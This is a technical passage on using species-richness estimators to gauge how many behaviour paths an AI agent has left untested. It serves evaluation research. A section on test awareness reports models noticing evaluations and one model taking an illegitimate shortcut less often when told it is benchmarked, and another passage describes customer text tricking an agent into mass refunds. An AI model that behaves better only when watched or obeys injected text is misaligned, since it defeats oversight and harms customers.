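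Two states each occurred in only one run and two in exactly two runs, so Chao2 is 6 + (4/5) × 2² / (2 × 2) = 6.8 states. Five runs are far too few for a serious estimate, but they show how the counting works. In run 3 the lookup timed out three times before the agent gave up and escalated the case, but the table has only a 1 for time-outs in that run. A tester who counted visits would record three time-outs, lose one of the two singletons and get an estimate of 6.2. Three time-outs in one run are no evidence that time-outs are common across runs, because they probably had the same cause.

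In the model, each state has a probability, π, that a run visits it at least once. These probabilities need not add up to one. In the table the observed shares add up to 2.6, which is the average number of different states per run. If the runs are independent and π stays the same, the number of runs that visit a state, out of t, follows the binomial distribution:

probability of exactly y runs = (t choose y) × π^y × (1 − π)^(t − y).

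The full model also multiplies these probabilities across states, which assumes that visits to different states are independent. This is false for an agent, which should not issue a refund before it has found the order. Chao2 does not need this assumption, because its proof uses only the expected values of f0, f1 and f2. Each of these is a sum over states of the probability that a state occurs in no runs, one run or two runs respectively. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when its terms depend on one another. Each term concerns one state across different runs, so only the runs have to be independent.

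Dependence between states within a run makes the estimate less certain. Suppose 200 runs produce 18 singleton states and 6 doubletons, which implies about 27 unseen states. Suppose the agent also has a rare branch with ten states that always occur together. One run that enters the branch raises f1 from 18 to 28 and the estimated unseen count from 27 to 65. The standard interval does not account for singletons that appear in groups, so it will often be too narrow for estimates of the number of states.

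In fuzzing, where one campaign can generate millions of inputs, researchers usually take a time interval as the sampling unit. Liyanage and Böhme's earlier experiments used 15-minute intervals and recorded which parts of the program the fuzzer reached in each. The main purpose was to avoid logging every input separately, but with agents, intervals can also keep a single event from making a path look common. If a payment service fails for ten minutes while a dozen runs are in progress, all twelve may follow the same time-out path. That path looks common when counted by run but is a singleton when counted by hour, which better reflects the single outage that caused it. In general, the sampling unit should be large enough to contain whatever makes runs resemble one another, such as an outage, a customer or a shared memory. Larger units leave fewer samples, which makes the estimate less precise.

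In theory, the size of the sampling unit should not change the expected estimate. Liyanage and colleagues therefore propose testing an estimate's reliability by recomputing it with different intervals. A tester can do the same by grouping agent runs into larger batches.

### A single long run

An agent that maintains a codebase may run for days and pass through thousands of states. A tester with only one such run cannot treat its steps as independent draws, because the agent's current state largely determines its next one. The simplest model of such a sequence is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

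This example shows how far Good and Turing's rule can go wrong on a Markov chain. Suppose that at each step the agent stays in its current state with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise moves to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution. In 1,000 steps it makes about 100 draws. If 20 states turn up in exactly one draw, the chance that another draw produces a new state is about 20/100, or 20 per cent. Only one step in ten involves a draw, so the chance of a new state at the next step is about 2 per cent.

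Applying the rule to the step-by-step log gives a different answer. A state drawn once is a singleton in the log only if the agent leaves it immediately, which happens one time in ten. The log therefore contains about 2 singletons instead of 20, and the rule gives 2/1,000, or 0.2 per cent, which is ten times too low. Chao1 is off by even more, estimating about 20 unseen states from the 100 draws but only about one from the 1,000 steps.

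Other kinds of dependence cause the opposite error. An agent that opens each file in a list only once produces only singletons. The rule then gives a 100 per cent chance of a new state, even when only one file is left.

In the first example, the tester can correct the problem by counting each uninterrupted stay in a state as one observation. More generally, the tester can keep only moments far enough apart that the agent's earlier state has little influence on its later one. This discards most of the data, and it works only if the agent can return to states it has left, which many agents cannot do. Once the support agent has refunded an order, for example, it cannot return to the state before the refund. Twenty runs with fresh starts therefore usually give a better picture of an agent's possible states than one run twenty times as long.

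### When earlier results choose the next test

Efficient testing often uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one. Guided fuzzers do this by keeping the inputs that reached new parts of a program and generating variations on them. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, defines the resulting *adaptive bias* at any point in a campaign as the number of new species a guided fuzzer finds with its next input minus the number found by a fuzzer that ignores its earlier results. Guidance helps find bugs, but it changes the probabilities π as the campaign proceeds.

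Bhardwaj proposes similar guidance for agents. His algorithm finds which of five coverage measures is furthest below its target and generates a test to raise it, for instance a request designed to trigger a tool the agent has not yet used. Using these guided runs in the framework's Chao1 estimate violates the estimator's assumptions. Another of his methods adjusts the number of runs to how much the agent's behaviour varies, so pooling the runs over-represents the most variable tasks. Stopping as soon as estimated coverage exceeds 90 per cent also biases the result, because the tester will tend to stop when the estimate is too high by chance.

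Red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make an agent misbehave, is adaptive almost by definition. A red-teamer who tries fifty variations of a successful attack turns a singleton into one of the most common paths in the log, while one who abandons each attack after a single success leaves many singletons. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the tester's habits. For fuzzing, Attanayake and colleagues note that estimators have tended to underestimate the true number, and suggest adaptive bias as one possible reason.

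A related problem arises when a program generates the tests and learns from its own successes. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse systems that generate candidates, keep those that pass a check, and retrain on them. In the simplest version of their model, each round multiplies the probability of everything already kept by e^η relative to everything else. With η = 1, an early find is about 22,000 times as likely after ten rounds as an undiscovered alternative that started with the same probability. Such a generator repeats itself, so its latest batch contains few singletons and Good and Turing's rule gives a small missing mass. That figure is correct for the current generator but, as Avestimehr and colleagues show, does not measure how much remains undiscovered over the whole history. Pulling the generator back towards a fixed starting distribution in every round limits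 the distortion. If the pull is as strong as the reward, the early find never becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative.

One proposal for dealing with adaptive bias in fuzzing is to trust the estimate only once f1 equals f2. Attanayake and colleagues trace it to earlier work, which claimed that guidance no longer makes much difference by that point. The earlier work also claimed that, from then on, there are at least as many singletons as unseen species, so f1 is an upper limit on f0. An upper limit would be useful because Chao1 provides only a lower one.

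The proof covers only the case in which all species are equally likely. For expected values it takes two lines. If each of S paths has a probability of 1/S, the formulas used to derive Chao1 give

E[f2] / E[f1] = (n − 1) / (2 × (S − 1)) and E[f1] / E[f0] = n / (S − 1).

The first ratio reaches 1 when n = 2S − 1, which is 199 runs for the agent with 100 equally likely paths. The second ratio is then slightly more than 2, and it keeps growing with n.

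The criterion can fail completely when paths have unequal probabilities. Suppose an agent has 50 paths with a probability of just under 2 per cent each, and 1,000 paths with a probability of one in a million each. After 100 runs the expected counts are 13.6 singletons and 13.7 doubletons, so the criterion is satisfied, but about 1,007 paths remain unseen. The common paths alone balance f1 and f2, while the rare ones have hardly begun to appear. The earlier work's hypothesis is that real programs seldom behave like this, and Attanayake and colleagues designed experiments to test it. No comparable evidence exists for agents, whose failures can easily combine several unlikely events. The criterion may also take many runs to satisfy. In the running example, singletons still outnumber doubletons by three to one after 200 runs.

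A tester can avoid this difficulty by keeping two sets of runs. The first uses tasks drawn at random, with the tasks and the number of runs both fixed in advance, and only these runs enter the estimate. The second is for finding faults, so it can be as adaptive as the tester likes. If it reveals paths that the random runs missed, the tester should list them beside the estimate.

### Paths that the tests cannot trigger

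A richness estimate, like an estimate of "maximum reachable coverage" in the fuzzing literature, covers only what the test inputs and conditions can reach. If an agent is tested with a simulated payment service that never fails, the runs cannot show what it does when payments fail. If nobody in the test suite writes in Portuguese or attaches a photograph of the wrong product, S excludes the paths that depend on such messages. More runs under the same conditions will never reveal those paths, and they do not affect f1 or f2.

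Attackers are a particularly difficult case because they choose their inputs. A customer might write a complaint containing text that the agent mistakes for an instruction to refund every order on the account. The probability of that path is zero or nearly zero when testers randomly sample ordinary complaints, but an attacker who has found the right wording can trigger it on almost every attempt. The missing mass therefore bounds the risk from new paths only while requests come from the population the tester sampled.

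The agent may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes pre-release tests of models and concludes that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language news report from 凤凰网科技, the AISI report found that in 96 per cent of the episodes of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. In separate work on whether models sabotage safety research, AISI found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from deployment data when asked to.

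An agent that suspects it is being tested may not act differently, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if agents behaved better when tested. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results a lot if the description was correct and worsened them a lot if it was wrong.

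Other results are more worrying. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent with one added line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark. For the preceding version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice did the work in a couple of days, used one environment for this comparison and describes the results as very tentative. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws on Anthropic's own examination of Mythos 5.2's internal workings. In 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema objects that Anthropic published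 almost nothing about the size or direction of those effects.

An agent that suspects a test in only some runs can still affect a richness estimate. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of test runs and never follows a certain path in those runs, but follows it in 10 per cent of the others. Each test run then has a 0.4 per cent chance of showing the path, and 200 runs have a 45 per cent chance of missing it. In service, where the agent might rarely suspect a test, the path could turn up in nearly one run in ten. If the agent suspected a test every time, the path would never appear in testing.

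The most direct remedy is to sample from real use. Bhardwaj recommends computing coverage from recorded production traces, mainly because this requires no additional model calls. Such traces also contain real customers and failures, and the agent's behavior in them is less likely to be affected by signs of a test. But they bring back some dependence between runs, since one dissatisfied customer may write six times in an afternoon. Sampling customers at random and treating all of each customer's conversations as one sampling unit handles this dependence. The sample still covers only requests that customers made during the logged period, before any attacker had found wording that works.

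## Deciding when two runs count as the same path

Before counting, the tester decided that two runs follow the same path if they call the same tools in the same order. This rule gives an estimate of 66.9 paths for the support agent. Other rules give estimates from 13 to 20,000 for the same 200 runs.

The Chao1 estimate for a single log depends on what the analyst counts. *Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* uses the sequence A, B, A, C, B, D, A, C, E, in which each letter stands for an activity in a business process. The sequence has five different activities, two of which occur once and two twice, so Chao1 (without the factor (n − 1)/n) gives an estimate of 6. If the analyst counts pairs of consecutive activities instead, there are seven different pairs, six of which occur once and one twice, and the same formula gives 25.

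### From tool sets to full text

Suppose a customer complains about a $40 order, and four runs of the support agent on that complaint go like this:

| Run | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| C | `lookup_order`, `process_refund` (40), `send_confirmation` |
| D | `lookup_order`, `lookup_order`, `process_refund` (40), `send_confirmation` |
| E | `lookup_order`, `send_confirmation`, `process_refund` (40) |
| F | `lookup_order`, `process_refund` (400), `send_confirmation` |

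The four runs count as one path if the tester compares only the set of tools used. Comparing the sequence of tool names gives three paths, since only C and F match. Collapsing immediate repeats leaves two, because D then matches C and F. With arguments included, all four differ. If the tester instead compares the order database after each run, C, D and E are identical, and only F differs, because it refunded ten times the right amount.

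The table lists the main choices, roughly from coarse to fine.

| Abstraction | What it keeps | What it loses | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of tools used | Which tools the run called | Order, repeats, arguments, wording | Finding risky combinations of tools |
| Tool names, repeats collapsed | The order of the steps | Number of retries, arguments, wording | Agents that often retry a call |
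| Tool names in order | Order and repeats | Arguments, wording | Checking procedure, such as lookup before refund |
| Names plus arguments | Amounts, recipients, search terms | Tool results, wording of the reply | Checking limits on money or access |
| Environment state after the run | What the run changed | Order, failed attempts, information the agent only read | Estimating damage to data or accounts |
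| Cluster of meaning | What the run amounted to, in the labeller's judgement | Whatever the labeller overlooks | Checking advice and promises to customers |
| Full text | Everything | Nothing | Debugging a single run |

Five of these abstractions form a strict order. Two runs with the same full text must have the same names and arguments, and so the same sequence of names, the same collapsed sequence and the same set of tools. Environment states and clusters of meaning don't fit into that order. The database comparison merges runs C and E, which have different sequences, and separates C from F, which have the same sequence. Moving from tool sequences to environment states therefore neither coarsens nor refines the grouping, and the true number of paths can rise or fall.

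One advantage of tool sets is that their number has a known upper limit. Yagubyan's ten tools allow ten billion sequences of ten calls but only 1,024 sets. Tool sets also suit some safety questions. For example, a tester can check whether an agent read private records and emailed outsiders in the same run. But sets don't record order, so a tester can't tell from them whether the agent asked for approval before or after acting.

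Collapsing repeated calls makes sense when a second lookup means only that the first one timed out. It is a poor choice if the tester worries about an agent calling a paid service 500 times in a row, since that run would count as the same path as one with a single call.

The environment's final state shows what a run changed, which usually matters more than the steps the agent took. It doesn't show harm that changes nothing, such as opening another customer's file. It also doesn't show failed attempts. If the agent tries to delete an account and the system refuses, the run ends in the same state as one in which the agent never tried.

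For safety testing, the important question about any abstraction is whether it puts runs the tester would accept and runs the tester would reject in the same path. The tool-name sequence does this with C and F.

The tester can fix this particular problem without keeping every argument by splitting `process_refund` into two labels, one for refunds up to the value of the order and one for larger refunds. If one of the 54 runs on the most common path turns out to be an overpayment, it becomes a new singleton, and the observed number of paths rises to 41 and the estimate from 66.9 to 70.9. The estimate changes little, but the overpayment is now listed as a separate path. Such labels cover only the dangers that the tester thought of in advance.

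### The same 200 runs at four levels of detail

The following figures show what might happen if the tester re-labelled the 200 runs of the running example at four levels of detail. The traces and formulas are unchanged.

| Abstraction | Observed | f1 | f2 | Chao1 | 95% interval | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool sets | 12 | 2 | 2 | 13.0 | 12 to 23 | 92% |
| Tool names in order | 40 | 18 | 6 | 66.9 | 48 to 126 | 60% |
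| Names plus arguments | 170 | 150 | 12 | 1,102.8 | 664 to 1,932 | 15% |
| Full text | 200 | 200 | 0 | 20,000.5 | none | 1% |

The three intervals do not overlap, so the choice of abstraction matters far more here than sampling variation. It also matters more than the choice of estimator, since the estimates for tool sequences ranged only from 57.9 to 71.5. A company could truthfully advertise 92 per cent coverage from a log that gives 15 per cent under a different abstraction, so readers cannot interpret either figure unless the abstraction is stated with it.

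The estimate for full text contains no information about the agent at all, because Chao1 depends only on the number of runs when every run is unique. With the observed number and f1 both equal to n, the form for f2 = 0 becomes

n + ((n − 1)/n) × n × (n − 1)/2 = n + (n − 1)²/2,

which for 200 runs is 200 + 199²/2 = 20,000.5. An agent with 50,000 possible texts and an agent with infinitely many would very often produce the same estimate. More runs would not help unless some of them started to match. At 400 runs without a match, the formula gives 80,000.5.

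Slightly coarser abstractions have nearly the same problem. If exactly one pair of the 200 runs had matched, the estimate would be about 19,700. A second matching pair would halve it, to about 9,750. The estimate for names plus arguments is more reliable because it is based on 12 doubletons, but three-quarters of the runs are still singletons, and many of those may differ only in how the agent phrased a search.

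Computing the estimate at several levels takes little extra work once the traces are in one format. *SpeciAL4PM* (Kabierski, Imenkamp and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python library that can apply several definitions of a species to one event log. A species can be a single activity, a consecutive pair, a longer fragment or a whole trace, and users can add their own definitions. For an agent, an added definition could distinguish the two kinds of refund.

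### Merging paths can raise the estimate

Coarsening an abstraction can never increase the true number of paths. Each coarse path is one or more fine paths put together, so there are at most as many coarse paths as fine ones. It would be natural to expect Chao1 to behave in the same way, but it doesn't. These are the effects of a single merger in the running example:

| What the tester merges | Observed | f1 | f2 | Chao1 |
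|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 18 | 6 | 66.9 |
| Two singletons | 39 | 16 | 7 | 57.2 |
| A singleton and a common path | 39 | 17 | 6 | 63.0 |
| A singleton and a doubleton | 39 | 17 | 5 | 67.8 |
| A doubleton and a common path | 39 | 18 | 5 | 71.2 |
| Two doubletons | 39 | 18 | 4 | 79.3 |

Each merge lowers the observed number of paths by one, but the estimate of unseen paths depends on f1² divided by f2. Merging two singletons removes both from f1 and adds a doubleton, so the estimate falls by almost ten. Merging a doubleton into a common path leaves f1 unchanged and reduces f2, so the estimate rises. A tester who decides that two slightly different escalation routes are the same may therefore see coverage fall.

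Small counts are unstable, which explains part of this, but the effect can also appear in the averages. Suppose an agent has 10 common paths, 20 paths with a probability of 1 per cent each, and 100 paths with a probability of 1 in 2,000 each. Putting the expected counts for 200 runs into the formula gives about 55, although the agent has 130 paths. If the tester merges the 20 middling paths into one of the common ones, the true number falls to 110 and the formula's result rises to match it. The middling paths had supplied most of the doubletons, which kept the estimate of unseen paths low. After the merger, all the remaining rare paths have the same probability, and Chao's bound is exact in that case. The estimate would still vary widely between experiments, because the merged data contain only 0.45 doubletons on average.

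A finer abstraction must have at least as many paths as a coarser one made by merging them, so if the coarser abstraction gives a higher estimate, that estimate is also a lower bound for the finer one. This is only safe if the tester chose both abstractions in advance. If a tester tries twenty ways of merging paths and reports the one with the highest or lowest estimate, that choice mostly reflects chance.

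### When the labels are wrong

Even a sensible rule can be misapplied. A script might leave a timestamp in the label, or a developer might rename a tool halfway through the tests. A language model might label one run "refund after check" and another run on the same path "checked order, then refunded". Each of these mistakes can turn a run on a common path into a false singleton.

Suppose this happens to four of the 200 runs, all on common paths. The observed number rises from 40 to 44 and f1 from 18 to 22, and the estimate becomes

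44 + (199/200) × 22² / (2 × 6) = 84.1.

An error rate of 2 per cent has added 17 paths to the estimate. Four are the false labels themselves, and the other 13 come from squaring f1. Errors in the opposite direction lower the estimate. If the labeller had mistaken four genuine singletons for common paths, it would be 52.3.

More testing increases the error that false singletons cause in Chao1. Suppose an agent has only 20 paths, all of them common, and the labeller gives 2 per cent of runs a unique false label. After 1,000 runs there are 20 false singletons and no doubletons, and Chao1 is about 230. After 10,000 runs it is about 20,100. Chao1 is no longer a lower bound on any real quantity, because the labeller never runs out of new false labels. *Determining Window Sizes* points out that one-off errors can keep a log from ever appearing complete, and favours judging completeness by sample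 coverage, which a few stray events hardly affect. That works if the number of errors stays fixed, but with a constant error rate of 2 per cent, the estimated chance of a new path, f1/n, can never fall much below 2 per cent.

Microbiologists have the same problem on a much larger scale. They identify bacteria and viruses in a sample by sequencing fragments of DNA, and a few misread letters can make a familiar organism look like a new one. According to *Ironing out the wrinkles in the rare biosphere through improved OTU clustering*, an earlier review had suggested that small sequencing errors accounted for most of the "rare biosphere", the organisms that surveys had found only once or a few times. The study measured the effect by sequencing mixtures of known composition. A tester can do something similar by giving the labeller copies of a trace with only the wording changed and counting how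 often the label changes.

Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, proposed a statistical correction. It discards the observed number of singletons and estimates the true number from the species that occurred two, three and four times, which are less likely to be errors. The derivation starts from the same Cauchy-Schwarz inequality as Chao1, moved up one step so that it links f1, f2 and f3 instead of f0, f1 and f2. With a further adjustment that uses f4, the formula for large samples is

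corrected f1 = 2 × f2² / (3 × f3) + 2 × f2 × (f2/(3 × f3) − f3/(4 × f4)).

Chiu and Chao applied the correction to viral DNA from pig faeces. Of 8,833 apparent species in the sample, 8,025 were singletons. The correction reduced the singletons to 2,831, and Chao1 fell from 62,057 to 10,261. In a second sample, from reclaimed water, the estimate fell from 70,299 to 7,134. The water had seemed to contain more kinds of virus than the faeces, but the correction reversed that order. Labelling errors could reverse a comparison between two agents in the same way. However, the size of any correction depends heavily on the method. Two earlier methods had put the number of species in the faeces at 1,990 and at 846,113.

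The correction isn't suitable for most agent tests. In the running example, with f2 = 6, f3 = 4 and f4 = 3, it would reduce the 18 singletons to 8. The corrected estimate would be 35.3 paths, fewer than the 40 already seen. If f4 were 1, the corrected number of singletons would be zero. Chiu and Chao found in simulations that their formula gave too few singletons when samples were fairly small and species very unequal, and their smallest samples had 2,000 individuals. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* applied the correction to insect DNA but had to adapt it because sparse data sometimes produced negative results. A tester with 18 singletons can more easily read all 18 traces.

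In the simulations, the number of singletons kept growing with the sample when 10 per cent of individuals received a false new label, but eventually fell when there were no errors. A tester can look for such errors by plotting f1, the number of singletons, against the number of runs, though after only 200 runs a rising curve may just mean that testing has barely begun.

Removing all singletons is not a solution. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, warn that Chao1 gives meaningless results on data from algorithms that remove singletons, as some programs for cleaning DNA data do. In the running example, deleting them would leave 22 paths, a Chao1 of 22 and apparent coverage of 100 per cent. Agent testers can easily make this mistake with clustering software that requires at least two members per cluster or sets isolated points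 aside as noise. *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics* notes that the program DADA2 removes singletons while Deblur keeps them, so a richness estimate is hard to interpret unless the report names the tool.

#### Similarity thresholds

Errors are one reason why microbiologists group similar sequences instead of requiring exact matches. They choose a threshold, often 3 per cent, and treat sequences that differ by less as one unit. *Alignment and clustering of phylogenetic markers* tested how much such choices matter, using a data set for which the species were known. Grouping the sequences by their true species gave a Chao1 estimate of 67. With thresholds between 1 and 5 per cent and various methods of comparing and grouping, the estimates ranged from 84 to 466, so all were too high, and the highest was almost seven times the correct figure.

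Changing the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. In *Amplicon Sequence Variants Artificially Split Bacterial Genomes into Separate Clusters*, 27.4 per cent of the groups at the 3 per cent threshold contained more than one species when the whole gene was used, compared with 4.1 per cent for exact matching. But one bacterium can carry several slightly different copies of the gene, so exact matching can count a single organism as several. Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse. *ASV vs OTUs clustering* favours exact matching, partly because grouping lowered the estimates of richness and reversed the direction of some correlations.

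Clustering agent runs by meaning raises the same difficulty. The usual method turns each trace or reply into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and groups those whose embeddings are close together. "Your refund has been approved" and "your refund has not been approved" differ by one word and may well land in the same cluster, while two differently worded approvals may land in different ones.

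Similarity also doesn't divide runs neatly into paths. Run 1 may resemble run 2, and run 2 may resemble run 3, while runs 1 and 3 have little in common. Chao1 requires each run to be assigned to one path, so the result in such cases depends on the clustering method. One common method adds a run to a group if it resembles any member, which can put very different runs in the same group. Another requires it to resemble every member, which produces more and smaller groups. Two testers using the same threshold can therefore get different estimates if their software uses different clustering methods.

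### Abstractions in recent research on agents

In 2026, several research groups published abstractions for agent runs, built to predict success, explain behaviour or save computation rather than to estimate unseen paths. Their results still help in choosing an abstraction, especially in deciding whether to include arguments.

Yagubyan measured the similarity of tool sequences and arguments separately in 1,140 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments. Differences in tool sequence account for some of that gap, because the measure compares arguments call by call and gives a step an argument score of zero when the two runs use different tools. Argument similarity was 0.52 for vague requests such as "What should I focus on this week?", compared with 0.72 for well-defined tasks.

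Agents failed more often when their tool sequences varied more between runs. They completed 90.2 per cent of runs correctly where the sequences were most alike, and 61.2 per cent where they were less alike. Differences in arguments had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan calls these differences "benign", and many were, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. These results are a good reason to count tool sequences if the tester wants to know how many ways the agent can do a job.

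This is a weak reason to ignore arguments in a safety test. Yagubyan's scoring checked that the agent had called the required tools, that key arguments matched a pattern, and that the reply contained what the user had asked for. None of these checks covered actions beyond the task. An agent that emailed Alice as instructed and also sent her message to a stranger could still pass. If paths are compared only by tool names, its path would be the same as that of an agent that emailed two intended recipients. This abstraction therefore counts some safe and unsafe runs as the same path, and the experiment did not test how often that happens.

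Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, found that whether including arguments helps when comparing runs depends on the tools. They ran three models ten times on each task in three simulated environments, and used the agreement between runs to predict whether the agent would succeed in at least half of them. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a successful task above a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Including arguments raised the average from 0.794 to 0.811. It made the largest difference in ALFWorld, a text-based household, where it raised one model's score from 0.807 to 0.907. The command `go to` accounted for 41 to 60 per cent of the steps there, and only its argument showed where the agent was going. In AppWorld, where the agents used 173 to 227 different functions of simulated phone apps, tool names alone did slightly better.

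A coding agent that does nearly everything through a command line is an extreme case of the ALFWorld problem. Its tool sequence may be `bash`, `bash`, `bash` whether it is listing files or deleting them, so the tester needs to compare at least the name of the command inside each call.

The same experiments show what happens when an abstraction is too fine or too coarse for the data. In AppWorld, the number of different action sequences in ten runs predicted success about as well as chance, with scores between 0.476 and 0.531. The runs there averaged 16 to 28 steps, so probably almost every run was unique and nearly every task received the same count of ten. The set of action types was too coarse for WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it scored exactly 0.5 for all three models. Agents there do little besides search and click, so the sets were presumably always the same.

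*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared several ways of measuring agreement between runs on customer-service and other tool-using tasks, including by the set of action types, their frequencies and their order. Agreement between action sets was among the best predictors of success, as was a method in which a language model read two complete transcripts and decided whether they had reached the same outcome.

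A language model used in this way can recognise that two quite different sequences did the same job. But it judges only the outcome relevant to the task, so it would probably count two runs that refund the right customer as equivalent even if one had opened other customers' records on the way. It also compares runs in pairs, so, as with similarity scores, it may match run A with B and B with C but not A with C, and the runs then can't be grouped consistently into paths.

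#### Graphs of equivalent states

Ma and colleagues' own method merges equivalent states from different runs into a graph, with states as points and actions as arrows between them, instead of comparing whole sequences. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Ten successful runs, totalling 60 actions, reduced to 11 states and 14 distinct arrows. Five runs started by looking around, and five went straight to a countertop. All ten later reached a second countertop and took the same actions from there. Comparing whole sequences would count the two openings as different paths, but the graph shows that the runs differed only in how they searched.

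In this method, a state includes what the agent has learned as well as the condition of its surroundings. In AppWorld, it consists of the successful calls that changed something and the requests for information that received an answer. An agent that has read a private file is therefore in a different state from one that has not, a difference that comparing databases would miss. Failed attempts to change something appear only as arrows, so a tester who counts states should count the arrows as well. Ma and colleagues list wrongly merged states as a limitation of the method, and warn against using high consistency alone to authorise consequential actions. In WebShop, some agents behaved very consistently but failed a task in all ten runs.

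*GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar graph for agents that operate apps and websites by looking at the screen. It merges screens by function instead of appearance. Two product pages with different layouts count as the same state if both let the agent buy an item. A page for entering directions and a page showing the route count as different states, even though they look alike. Across eight agents and six apps and websites, on average 60.4 per cent of failures occurred in 20 per cent of the states.

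This abstraction merges correct and incorrect actions by design, because it is meant for calculating a failure rate for each state. Zhang and colleagues therefore also examine the transitions between states to find which step went wrong. For a richness estimate, "on a purchase page" would be a useful state for finding out which parts of an app the tests had reached, but not whether the agent was about to buy the right item. The rarest quarter of states accounted for only about 4 per cent of the interactions in three of the apps and websites, so finding the rare states takes many runs even at this coarse level.

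#### Categories made by a language model

Writing an abstraction by hand is laborious when the actions are free-form commands. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) had a language model do it for an agent that tries to break into deliberately vulnerable computers. The model read the traces of 20 runs on each computer, proposed categories for the agent's commands and the computer's responses, and merged categories with similar meanings. It then assigned each step of each trace a command category and a response category. A response might be labelled `EXPLOITABLE_FILE` or `ERROR_NONE`.

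The Alergia algorithm then combined the 20 simplified traces into a small Markov chain. It builds a tree of all the observed sequences and merges points from which the runs continue in similar ways. In the chain for one machine, once the agent had found a way to gain full control, it used it immediately only 30 per cent of the time and otherwise kept exploring. The categories evidently kept information that mattered for the task. When Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used the chains to guide a much smaller model, its successful break-ins rose from 3 to 17 out of 60 attempts with the best of four methods, but the other three helped little or not at all.

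Both stages can distort a richness estimate. The language model derives its categories from the runs it is given, so adding runs can change the labels of old ones, which can change f1 and f2. A tester can avoid this by fixing the categories on one set of runs and applying them to a fresh set, with a label for steps that fit none of them. The merging stage tends to hide rare paths. If a branch occurs in only one of 20 runs, there is very little evidence that it continues differently from its neighbours, so the algorithm may merge it with them. This makes the diagram easier to read but removes the singletons that Chao1 depends on. The tester should therefore count paths in the labelled traces before merging.

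Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instructed the language model to merge labels with similar meanings. They did not examine whether the resulting categories mix safe and unsafe actions, a distinction that would be hard to draw for an agent whose whole task is to break in. For a support agent, though, "update customer record" might cover both correcting a misspelt name and changing the bank account that receives the refund.

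#### States that preserve only success

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, looked for the least information an agent needs to carry from one step to the next. An agent normally receives its entire history at every step. They replaced this history with a short summary that a small program updates after each action, and used a language model to improve the program over many rounds of trial and selection. This cut the text the agent had to read by up to 71 per cent in ALFWorld and up to 57 per cent in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. The agent's success rate did not change significantly (an estimated gain of 1.7 percentage points, with an interval from −1.8 to +5.3).

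Two histories that produce the same summary are the same state under this abstraction, so the learned states could be used for counting, but the standard by which Chittepu and colleagues judged the summaries makes that difficult. The strictest standard they discuss would require the agent to choose each action with nearly the same probability as before. A weaker one would require the same success rate, and theirs requires only that the success rate not fall by much. They prove that any summary meeting a stricter standard also meets the weaker ones, to the same tolerance, but the reverse doesn't hold. They wanted the shortest summaries, which the weakest standard permits.

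It also permits summaries that discard anything the score does not measure. Suppose a customer asks the support agent not to contact her at work. If the test awards success for a correct refund, a summary that omits her request still passes, and the histories of customers who did and did not make that request can become the same state. The agent may then behave acceptably with only one of two such customers, and the count of states would not increase. Because ordinary program code produces the summaries, a tester can at least read it to see which details they drop before using them as labels.

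## Rare paths, endless path sets and the chance of something new

Even with a sound abstraction, correct labels and independent runs, a tester cannot put an upper limit on the number of paths an agent has. Imagine a second support agent that behaves exactly like the first in 99.9 per cent of runs. In the other 0.1 per cent, it follows one of a million additional paths, each with a probability of one in a billion. The chance that 200 runs miss all of these paths is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82 per cent. When that happens, the log could have come from either agent, so a log that gives a Chao1 estimate of 67 paths for the first agent gives the same estimate for the second, which has a million more.

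### Why there is a lower limit but no upper one

This example rules out any useful upper limit computed from the runs alone. Suppose a statistical method gives a limit that is high enough at least 95 per cent of the time for every possible agent. Let q be the probability that its limit for the first agent is below a million. The probability that its limit for the second agent is below a million, and so too low, is then at least 0.82 × q. This probability can't exceed 5 per cent, so q can be no more than about 6 per cent. The limit for the first agent must therefore be a million or more at least about 94 per cent of the time, even if that agent has only 70 paths. Repeating the argument with more paths that share less probability shows that the limit must be infinite at least 95 per cent of the time.

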